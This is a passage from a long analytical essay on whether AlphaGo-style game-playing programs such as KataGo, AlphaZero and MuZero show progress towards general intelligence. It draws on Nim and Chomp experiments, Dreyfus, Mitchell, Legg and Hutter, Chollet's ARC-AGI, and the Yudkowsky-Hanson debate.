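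He measured the value of these aids by leaving them out of two-day training runs. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to the endgame, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without the predictions of score and ownership, it needed 1.65 times as much. If the two effects multiply, the aids together made learning about 2.6 times faster. Four improvements less specific to Go together made it about 3.6 times faster, so knowledge of Go accounted for less than half of the gain.

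### Other goals and questions about the game

AlphaZero's trained network would not adapt if the goal changed from winning to losing. Losing to an opponent who is trying to win takes no skill, but if both players are trying to lose, it becomes a different game. Reversing the value network's estimates would not give the right answers in that game, because they predict what happens when both sides try to win. The training method would probably adapt, since AlphaZero's programmers could reverse the reward and train it again.

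KataGo is slightly more flexible. Its network predicts the score as well as the winner, so its search can aim for a mixture of winning and gaining points. Wu added this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for games with extra stones. KataGo has this flexibility because Wu anticipated that people would care about the score.

The same applies to questions about a position. KataGo can estimate who is likely to own a corner, because Wu gave it an output for that, but it has no output for the reason. Getting explanations in words required human comments and a different kind of system. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes how researchers used KataGo to annotate more than 10 million positions with its preferred moves, likely continuations and numerical estimates, and trained a language model on these together with 100,000 human comments on Go positions.

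### A game with a short solution

Go has no known formula for perfect play, so researchers cannot check directly whether a program has learned the principle behind the game. They can do so in Nim, which has such a formula. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Perfect play depends on the nim-sum. To calculate it, write each heap in binary and check each column. If a column contains an odd number of ones, write 1 below it, and otherwise write 0. Here is the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

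| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010, or 2. A player wins by making it zero, and the only way to do that here is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which removes the odd 1 from the middle column. The opponent must then change one heap, which always makes the nim-sum nonzero, and the first player can always bring it back to zero. Since the empty board has a nim-sum of zero, the player who keeps restoring it takes the last counter.

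A person can learn this rule in a few minutes and apply it to any number of heaps. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, a study that the journal *Machine Learning* published in revised form in 2026, tested whether a program in the style of AlphaZero would learn to play as if it knew the rule. They trained it on boards of five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on, and checked how often its value network correctly predicted the winner:

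| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

On seven heaps, the policy network's moves were also hardly better than random, even though these games are tiny compared with Go. Nim is difficult because covering one heap can remove all information about who is winning, so a network cannot start from a rough judgement and gradually refine it. In Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead.

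Search did not always correct the policy network's errors. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight. By Zhou and Riis's figures, the search tried the winning move about once in its first 65,536 simulations, and about nine times in more than four million. The whole game has only 3,840 positions, but the search kept returning to the ones the network favoured.

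Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can win by steering games towards positions it knows. KataGo is close to a champion against ordinary opponents, but the ring attack shows that it is not an expert.

### Is the network or the training to blame?

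To find out why their program struggled, Zhou and Riis replaced its networks with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for every position and cannot generalise. On five heaps, the table for choosing moves reached 80% accuracy, about twice that of the policy network. Self-play had therefore generated good answers for most positions, and the network had failed to learn them.

They also tried a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps, so the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training, which confirms that their setup works. But the strategy is so simple that the comparison can't show that the nim-sum was the only obstacle.

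A network can contain the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports one with only 4,323 adjustable numbers that plays perfectly in all 512 positions of Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters. The strategy was written directly into its weights, without training. The problem, at least on small boards, is therefore how a network would find the rule.

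In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found further evidence that the training signal matters. They used Chomp, a game in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a 10×11 board, their version of AlphaZero chose a best move in only 47% of the positions they checked from its own games. When they added the correct moves from an exact solver to its training, it chose a best move every time.

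The improved program was still not an expert. It found a best move in 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. On square boards, the ordinary version had found every winning move in the recorded games. Square Chomp has an easy solution, in which a player leaves two equal arms of squares and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. So self-play can find a simple strategy, but it failed when a single column was added.

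Zhou and Riis used a small network and tried few alternatives, and they do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. Riis has since proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, this lets the network learn how to restore a nim-sum of zero from the change the opponent has just made. But the idea came from a person who already understood Nim, and it did not help Kong and colleagues in Chomp.

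### How much practice do the programs need?

Wu's records for KataGo show roughly how many games it needed to reach each level:

| Level | Training games |
|---|---|
| Strong amateur | 0.4 million |
| Strong professional | 1.0 million |
| Superhuman | 2.5 million |

Someone who played ten games every day for thirty years would play about 110,000, which is surely more than most professionals play. KataGo needed about nine times as many to reach professional strength, even with its Go-specific aids. The first run of AlphaGo Zero used about 45 times the human total, and AlphaZero used about 190 times. This gap matters a great deal to researchers who define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

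The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs. A professional studies with teachers and learns opening sequences that other people developed over centuries, while KataGo started from random moves. A fair comparison would also count the games behind that inherited knowledge. But unlike KataGo, people can learn from an explanation, so they do not need to repeat those games.

### Missing examples or missing understanding?

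People have blind spots too. Professionals overlooked good corner sequences for centuries until AlphaGo Zero played them, and KataGo's developer, lightvector, notes that many fights between groups are difficult even for players who have studied them all their lives. People also correct their mistakes through practice, as KataGo does. *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (lightvector, 2021) explains that users can submit positions KataGo misjudges, and it then plays training games from them and learns the moves that turn out well.

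This is a good reply to the claim that a single blunder proves a program understands nothing. It is less convincing for rings, because after months of training KataGo could handle the rings it had seen, but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain the defence to a novice, and that the variations that defeat a repaired KataGo look only slightly different to a human player.

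Lacking examples and lacking understanding overlap in KataGo's case. If a player needs separate examples for every kind of ring, that is a large part of what people mean when they say it does not understand rings. Measuring how far a correction spreads would be more useful than choosing between the two explanations. Researchers could train a program on small rings, test it on large ones, and count how many examples it needs before it stops losing to new variations. If a few examples fixed the whole class, the earlier failure would have been a gap in the data.

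Another test is whether the program responds when a rule changes. Tseng and colleagues found an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives this rule as part of its input, but its developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised, since the same shape is usually harmless and the rule almost never matters. The training data may therefore explain the error, but the network still had not learned to connect the rule with its consequences.

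Nim allows a cleaner version of this test. If the player who takes the last counter loses instead of winning, the nim-sum strategy still works until its next move would leave only heaps of one counter. The player must then leave an odd number of these heaps instead of the even number, or none, that the strategy would leave. Someone who understands the original game therefore has little to relearn. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of Nim for testing language models. In one, players dim light bulbs instead of reducing heaps, and in another they add stones up to fixed targets instead of removing them.

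The light bulbs would make no difference to a program like AlphaZero, which receives only numbers, but the version with added stones would change its inputs. Researchers could train it on ordinary Nim, then compare how much practice it and a new network need to learn the reversed game. If it needs as much as the new network, it has learned the positions of one game and not the idea that the two games share.

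## Is there one scale that runs from narrow to general intelligence?

A program that has blind spots at Go and fails at Nim can still be a step towards general intelligence if later programs can build on it. But calling AlphaGo a step assumes that narrow programs and general intelligence lie on the same scale, so that improving narrow programs brings us closer to general intelligence. People were already arguing about it in the 1960s, when the best game-playing program played checkers.

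### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success puts a researcher on the way to the final goal. He had seen it in machine translation in the 1950s, when researchers quickly got computers to look up words in a dictionary and many of them felt that a working translator was close. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation that they were wrong because they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

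The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found much the same pattern in game playing and problem solving, where programs did well on easy tasks and then stopped improving. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of a 1963 anthology on AI, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, later changed the man to a monkey in the comparison, and people usually quote that version.

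Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum" between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could have said just as truthfully that nobody had proved it impossible to turn lead into gold. The parody works because not knowing of a barrier is poor evidence that there is none, but Dreyfus still needed a reason to expect one.

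His reason was that intelligent activities come in separate kinds. Some, like Nim, have explicit rules and a solution that a computer can calculate. Chess and Go also have explicit rules, but far too many possibilities to work through. Everyday activities, including the use of language, have no complete rules, and nobody can list in advance what will be relevant to them. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus expected digital computers to succeed where they could calculate, to make little progress in chess and Go, and to make none in everyday activities.

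He based his view of chess on how people described their own play. He thought they first "zero in" on a promising part of the board and then "count out" the possible moves there. A computer could do the counting out, but he believed a person would have to do the zeroing in.

This is a good description of how AlphaGo plays. Its policy network zeroes in on promising moves, its search counts out what follows, and both run on digital computers. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had replied that being unable to imagine an algorithm for something does not show that none exists, and he was right about Go. To be fair to Dreyfus, he had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. A neural network comes fairly close to that, although engineers simulate it on ordinary digital chips.

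Dreyfus was also wrong to think computers would get stuck on language, since language models now translate well. But he could still be right that we can infer little about one kind of activity from success with another. Translation became good once researchers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text. Those networks owe almost nothing to the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s, so the early work was not a step towards them.

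### Mitchell's version and the replies

Mitchell (2021) updates the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, and the first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People had described each of them as a first step or a step towards something more general.

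Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense. By this she means both a large stock of everyday facts and the ability to use what one knows to recognise a situation, predict what will happen and decide what to do. It also includes the ability to abstract from particular cases and see analogies with earlier ones. She thinks this requires the basic and perhaps innate knowledge that infants have about space, time, causality, objects and other agents. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give this knowledge to a machine.

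Go requires very little of this. A program could therefore become perfect at Go without facing the obstacle, and its record at Go would be no evidence of whether it could overcome the obstacle.

Mitchell's second fallacy, which supports the first, is to assume that whatever is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. When DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked who found it challenging, and repeated Marcus's example of charades, which people find easy and which was far beyond any AI at the time. MuZero's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge is a similar case. If all tasks came in a single order of difficulty, a program that had mastered Go would presumably have mastered everything easier too.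 Tasks have no such order, so a superhuman Go program can lack abilities that every child has.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on Mitchell's paper after Eevee (2021) shared it on an online forum in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He found the claim about a continuum hard to judge because Mitchell discusses it so briefly. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn a new task from a few examples.

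Ngo also accepted Moravec's observation but added that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon objected in the same discussion that chess and Go are finite games, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI systems helped to produce in November 2026 supports Ngo's view, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

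Ngo also seems to have been right about GPT-3. OpenAI built its later GPT models by extending the same approach, and they can do far more than GPT-3 could. Deep Blue had no successors of this kind, because its makers built it to play only chess. Mitchell listed both systems as false first steps, and nobody could have told which would lead further from how impressive each was at the time.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* makes a similar case for game-playing programs. It accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, but argues that narrow work can carry over to some extent. Once researchers had mastered one game by searching a tree of moves, they could apply the technique to other problems of the same type, which is how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AlphaZero's learning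 algorithm as neither infinitely narrow nor infinitely general, since it can learn any board game. A program of this type did badly at Nim with seven heaps, so "any" is too strong, but the algorithm is certainly more general than any network it trains.

Mitchell has also made a more cautious claim. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports on a workshop where she argued that a chess program's intelligence may differ significantly from a person's, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This claim is easier to defend than calling the continuum a fallacy, but it rules out much less. In the forum discussion, a commenter called lukeprog complained that sceptics such as Mitchell and Marcus rarely say how fast they expect AI to improve, which makes it hard to tell when the evidence contradicts them.

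### What the tree can show

Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it rose about 12 metres. A monkey can climb higher than that in many trees, so anyone who measured progress towards the moon by height would have ranked the monkey ahead of the rocket. But engineers could build bigger rockets on the same principle, whereas a monkey can climb no higher than the tallest tree.

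The analogy therefore shows that a first step need not lead any further, but it doesn't show that first steps never do, or help us tell which ones will. To tell, we have to know whether people can extend the method, and what stops it when they try. Mitchell's argument about common sense is useful because it describes a possible obstacle. Deutsch also believes there is a break in the scale, but he puts it between systems that can create explanations and systems that cannot.

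The monkey in a 30-metre tree has covered a little less than one ten-millionth of the distance to the moon. Height is a sound scale for both the tree and the moon, but it doesn't show whether climbing will get anyone there. Similarly, if somebody found a scale that ran from narrow to general intelligence, AlphaGo could have a place on it and Dreyfus could still be right.

How far apart two systems seem also depends on whether we compare them by ratio or by difference. The *Review* guesses that chess might be 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 about 1%. It argues that GPT-3 is therefore closer to 100% than to chess, because it is a factor of 100 below 100% and a factor of 1,000 above chess. By subtraction, GPT-3 is 99 percentage points from 100% and less than one from chess. The *Review* admits that its numbers come from a crude rule of thumb, but better numbers would not tell us which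 comparison to use.

### Legg and Hutter's scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define a single scale, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg co-founded DeepMind three years later. They start with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. One of their examples of an environment is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. Playing Go against a particular opponent would be another.

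They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

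Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. A specialist gets all of the possible reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half of the possible reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's performance | Generalist's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
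| C | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.031** | **0.203** |

The generalist's score is six and a half times the specialist's, although the specialist is twice as good at C. If the generalist also became perfect at C, its score would rise only from 0.203 to 0.219. It would gain as much by raising its performance in A from 0.5 to about 0.56.

So a common scale can exist on which perfecting one game raises a system's score very little. The effect is far smaller for a real game than in the example. If the shortest program for Go and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, the game's weight would be about 10^−301. AlphaGo's victory was progress on this scale, as Hassabis says, but it was also the sort of progress Dreyfus mocked.

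However, the result in this example depends on which environment the specialist has mastered. A specialist that was perfect in A and useless elsewhere would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. The measure rewards breadth only because there are so many environments to collect reward from, and a few very simple ones can outweigh all the rest. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes this criticism and also objects that complexity is not the same as difficulty. For example, a program that plays Go perfectly by checking every possible continuation would be quite short, although no computer could ever finish running it. Go against this perfect opponent is therefore a fairly simple environment by Legg and Hutter's definition.

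Complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that choosing the reference machine, the equivalent of the language here, is far from trivial. If C were Go and the language had a short command for Go, C's complexity might drop from 5 to 1, which would raise its weight to 0.5. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.44, reversing their order even though neither agent had changed.

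Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. In this dispute, the measure is mainly useful for showing that a single scale from narrow to general intelligence can be defined without contradiction.

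To place AlphaZero on the scale, we would also have to decide whether to score the trained network or the learning procedure. The network trained on Go collects reward in Go and almost nowhere else. The learning procedure could collect some in many games, but it would lose a lot while it was still learning. Legg and Hutter illustrate this trade-off with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. The other explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it is behind by 900 to 936. In Legg and Hutter's measure, how much early rewards count depends on the environment. But practice before the test begins does not lower an agent's score, so the trained network would get full credit for what it learned in 21 million games.

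### Should practice count against a program?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that researchers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Skill alone therefore shows little about the system's intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

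His full formula averages over many tasks and many ways of learning them, but its core is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what the system has already seen in training. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a task with a difficulty of 10, and each has 2 units of built-in knowledge. If one needed 3 units of experience and the other 98, the first scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2 and the second 10/(2 + 98) = 0.1. A program that had already met every situation in the task would score zero, however well it performed, because it would have nothing left to generalise to.

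By this standard, AlphaZero's strength at Go counts for little, because it needed far more games than any person could play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which matters a great deal when asking where its knowledge came from but makes little difference here, because self-play also counts as experience. The measure also explains why Marcus and Sutton could draw opposite lessons from the same programs. Its denominator includes both built-in knowledge and experience, so replacing knowledge with more training improves the score only if the total shrinks.

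Chollet's definition fits Ngo's remark about data, and it is close to one the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave at the workshop in 2021. Millhouse and colleagues report that he described intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". Dennett contrasted it with competence, which even insect larvae can have without understanding the purpose of what they do. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, was more willing to call a system intelligent for being competent in a narrow domain. He sees intelligence as the acquisition of representations and rules that help to solve problems, and AlphaGo Zero did acquire these in Go.

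Learning efficiency may not be the whole of intelligence. Once a program has learned Go, its owners can copy it, so slow learning matters less for a program than for a person. It also seems odd to ignore differences in final ability. But Chollet's measure is a better guide than skill to how a system will handle a task that nobody has prepared it for, which is a large part of what people mean by "general".

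### ARC-AGI

Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI, to go with his definition. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the person or program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only very basic knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. This limits the advantage of built-in knowledge, and using a new rule for each puzzle limits the advantage of practice.

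According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version of the ARC test stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's competition winner reached 55.5%, and the 2025 winner reached 24.03% on a harder second version. The competition limits entrants' computing resources, so these scores don't show the best any AI could do at the time.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of available actions, but no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do, what the objects are for and what counts as winning. Later levels of a game combine ideas from earlier ones with new ideas. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games with 183 levels in all, and 110 more that the organisers keep back for evaluations and competitions.

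AlphaZero had the rules of each game, MuZero at least received a numerical reward, and both practised at great length. ARC-AGI-3 does not tell the player the rules or the goal, and it counts every action from the first time the player encounters the game.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the organisers score each completed level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. The baseline is based on people playing the game for the first time. If it is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1% for that level. An AI that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115%. *VISTA* (2026) adds that unfinished levels score zero and that later levels count for more.

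An AI can therefore get a low score even if it completes much of a game. Suppose a game has three levels, worth 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the total score. An AI that finished the first two levels with three times as many actions as the human baseline, and then got stuck, would score less than 6%.

By definition, a person who matches the baseline scores 100%. The organisers previewed six games in July 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, and that the best AI, StochasticGoose, reached an action efficiency of 12.58%. StochasticGoose was a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, which made it more like the AlphaGo family than a language model. Its score is too old to be much evidence about the general models of late 2026. By then researchers were testing such models on the public games with extra software around them.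 *Schema*, for example, describes a method that tries to work out the unknown game as a program.

An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on more than its ability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games made of short strings of text, modelled as closely as possible on five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. People take clearly fewer steps than AI models in the original games, but they did not in the text versions. This suggests that ARC-AGI-3 is hard for such models partly because it requires seeing and reasoning about space. However, some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the copies were not exact and may simply have been easier.

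Discovering rules can also be a serious difficulty. In another *DiG-bench* game, Gemini beat seven of the eight levels when it had the rules, but two when it had to discover them.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". This makes ARC useful for finding out what AI systems lack, but a low score doesn't fairly represent their abilities. Somebody could instead collect tasks that are easy for AI and hard for humans, such as Go. The human players also bring decades of experience with objects, pictures and other games, which the count of actions leaves out. Chollet's formula would count this background as built-in knowledge or experience, but nobody knows how to measure either in a person.

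### Two axes instead of one

In 2023, sixteen years after his paper with Hutter, Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI* with Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper takes a rather different approach, rating performance and generality separately. It measures performance mainly against skilled adults. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an Expert system as well as the top 10%, and a Virtuoso system as well as the top 1%, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system counts as general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

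| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Virtuoso | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The table omits the Competent and Expert levels, which had narrow examples but no general ones.

Morris and colleagues thus put both AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the narrow column, with AlphaZero at the top level and AlphaGo one level below. AlphaZero ranks higher only because it plays better. Its method also learned chess and shogi, but this doesn't change its place, because the generality axis has only two values and three board games are still a narrow set of tasks. Stockfish shares a cell with AlphaZero, although people wrote much of Stockfish's chess knowledge, because Morris and colleagues deliberately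 rate what a system can do and not how it came to do it. Their table therefore cannot help determine whether a system runs on its programmers' knowledge.

With two axes, we don't have to say whether ChatGPT in 2023 was more or less advanced than AlphaZero. It was far more general and far worse at Go. The two axes also make Mitchell's point easy to see, because a program can climb from Emerging to Superhuman in the narrow column without becoming more general.

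But the table shows only where each system stands. It would look the same whether the work on AlphaGo had taught researchers half of what they needed to build a general system or none of it. To find out, someone has to trace the method from one cell to the next and record what its makers had to add at each step.

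## What did researchers expect from AlphaGo's method, and what came of it?

Before the match in Seoul began, people were already predicting how widely AlphaGo's method would apply. DeepMind has since tried versions of it on a video game with hidden information, matrix multiplication and mathematical proofs. We can therefore check the predictions and see what DeepMind's researchers had to add when a problem suited the method less well than Go did.

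### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Since 2008 he had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether powerful AI might arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with one important insight could build a system that quickly outgrew the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to develop more like an economy, with many companies building and trading specialised parts, so no single system would get far ahead.

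In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during the match, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo as evidence for his side because DeepMind had jumped ahead with one insight and had not needed parts from the companies that already sold Go programs. AlphaGo's core also resembled DeepMind's Atari program, which had learned dozens of games without a team of experts for each. He added, though, that Go is much less rich than the real world and that people fully understand its rules.

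AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case that AI could improve quickly. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from October 2017, he pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. In Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to keep AI from improving quickly. Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any program needing to improve its own design. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo clearly wasn't a general AI.

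Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, so finding another tool is little evidence about whether a few would ever be enough. He thought progress had been slow across the whole range of work that people do, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

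Hanson was right that one well-defined game is weak evidence about general ability. But AlphaGo Zero added a tool that made several others unnecessary, including the ladder search, the stone patterns and the playouts, so it is some evidence that learning can replace a complicated combination of parts. Yudkowsky foresaw the reply that Go requires no facts about the outside world. He asked anyone who thought the need for such facts would hold AI back to write that assumption down so that later evidence could count against it, and DeepMind's work on proteins turned out to be a reasonable test of it.

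His 2016 post also said that anyone who thinks they see a mistake in AlphaGo's play should strongly suspect that they are wrong. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game with some strange moves, and Yudkowsky soon qualified this by adding that it was probably "superhuman with bugs". He expected better programs to settle the matter within a few years, as they had in chess. But Go programs still had bugs years later, when amateurs could beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones.

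### Hardware, data and effort

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to separate the merits of AlphaGo's method from the contributions of the computers, data and people behind it.

The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program. The smallest used 48 processors and one GPU, and Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than its best rivals. The largest version used the same method as the smallest, but its rating was well over 3,000 instead of about 2,200, roughly the difference between a professional and an amateur. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its own Go program.

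Facebook's program and a commercial one called Zen were already using neural networks and had improved quickly in the preceding months. This weakens Yudkowsky's picture of one company with an insight the others lacked. DeepMind also published its method, and other groups had reproduced it by 2019, so its lead didn't last long. The win was also less sudden than it looked. Brundage notes that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by only a year.

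Brundage said in advance that his opinion of the method would rise if a program reached the same level through self-play alone, and if networks like AlphaGo's succeeded at other games. DeepMind had done both by the end of 2017. AlphaGo Zero also needed far less hardware during play than the version that beat Lee, so improvements in the method clearly mattered.

But his main reservation still applies to the AlphaGo family. He wrote that researchers had mostly shown general approaches for building narrow systems, which does not imply much progress towards general approaches for building general systems. Even MuZero, the most flexible member of the family, had to learn each game separately.

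### What makes Go convenient

John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, thought much of the excitement was overstated. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* (Langford), he noted that researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search works unusually well in Go, so AlphaGo's method might not carry over to other board games. AlphaZero then beat the champion programs at chess and shogi, which showed that the method could carry over.

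Langford's other doubt, about exploration, has held up much better. DeepMind's Atari program did poorly at about a quarter of its games. He suspected that it explored only locally, by occasionally departing from its usual choice, and so could not find rewards that require a long series of correct actions. If a player has to pick the right one of four actions 20 times in a row, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. In Go, two players who move at random still produce a winner, so a program has something to learn from in its first game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play rarely earns a reward, MuZero scored zero.

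In 2017, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a fuller list of the features that make Go suit AlphaGo's method. The game involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and there are at most a few hundred moves to choose from. A program can simulate the effect of any move exactly. Games are fairly short and end in a clear result, so the program can play millions of them. There were also many human games to start from, although AlphaGo Zero soon showed that a program could do without them. Karpathy contrasted Go with a robot's task of picking goods from warehouse shelves, which has hardly any of these advantages.

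The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from 2026, calls AlphaGo the "cleanest worked example of the primitives of intelligence", meaning search, learning from experience and self-play. The example is so clean partly because Go itself is a clean problem. The table compares Go with three problems that DeepMind took on later.

| | Go | StarCraft II | Matrix multiplication | Proofs in Lean |
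|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everything visible | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choices at each step | About 200 | About 10^26 | Often over 10^12 | Any line of text |
| Clear result | Always | Always | Always | Only when a proof or disproof turns up |
| Practice | Self-play is enough | Self-play misses many strategies | The program can repeat the same puzzles | Someone must supply problems |

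### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made a much bolder claim for reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, he, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and generalisation. They argued that a single goal can require many abilities if the world is complicated enough. To eat well, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried the nuts and keep them from other squirrels.

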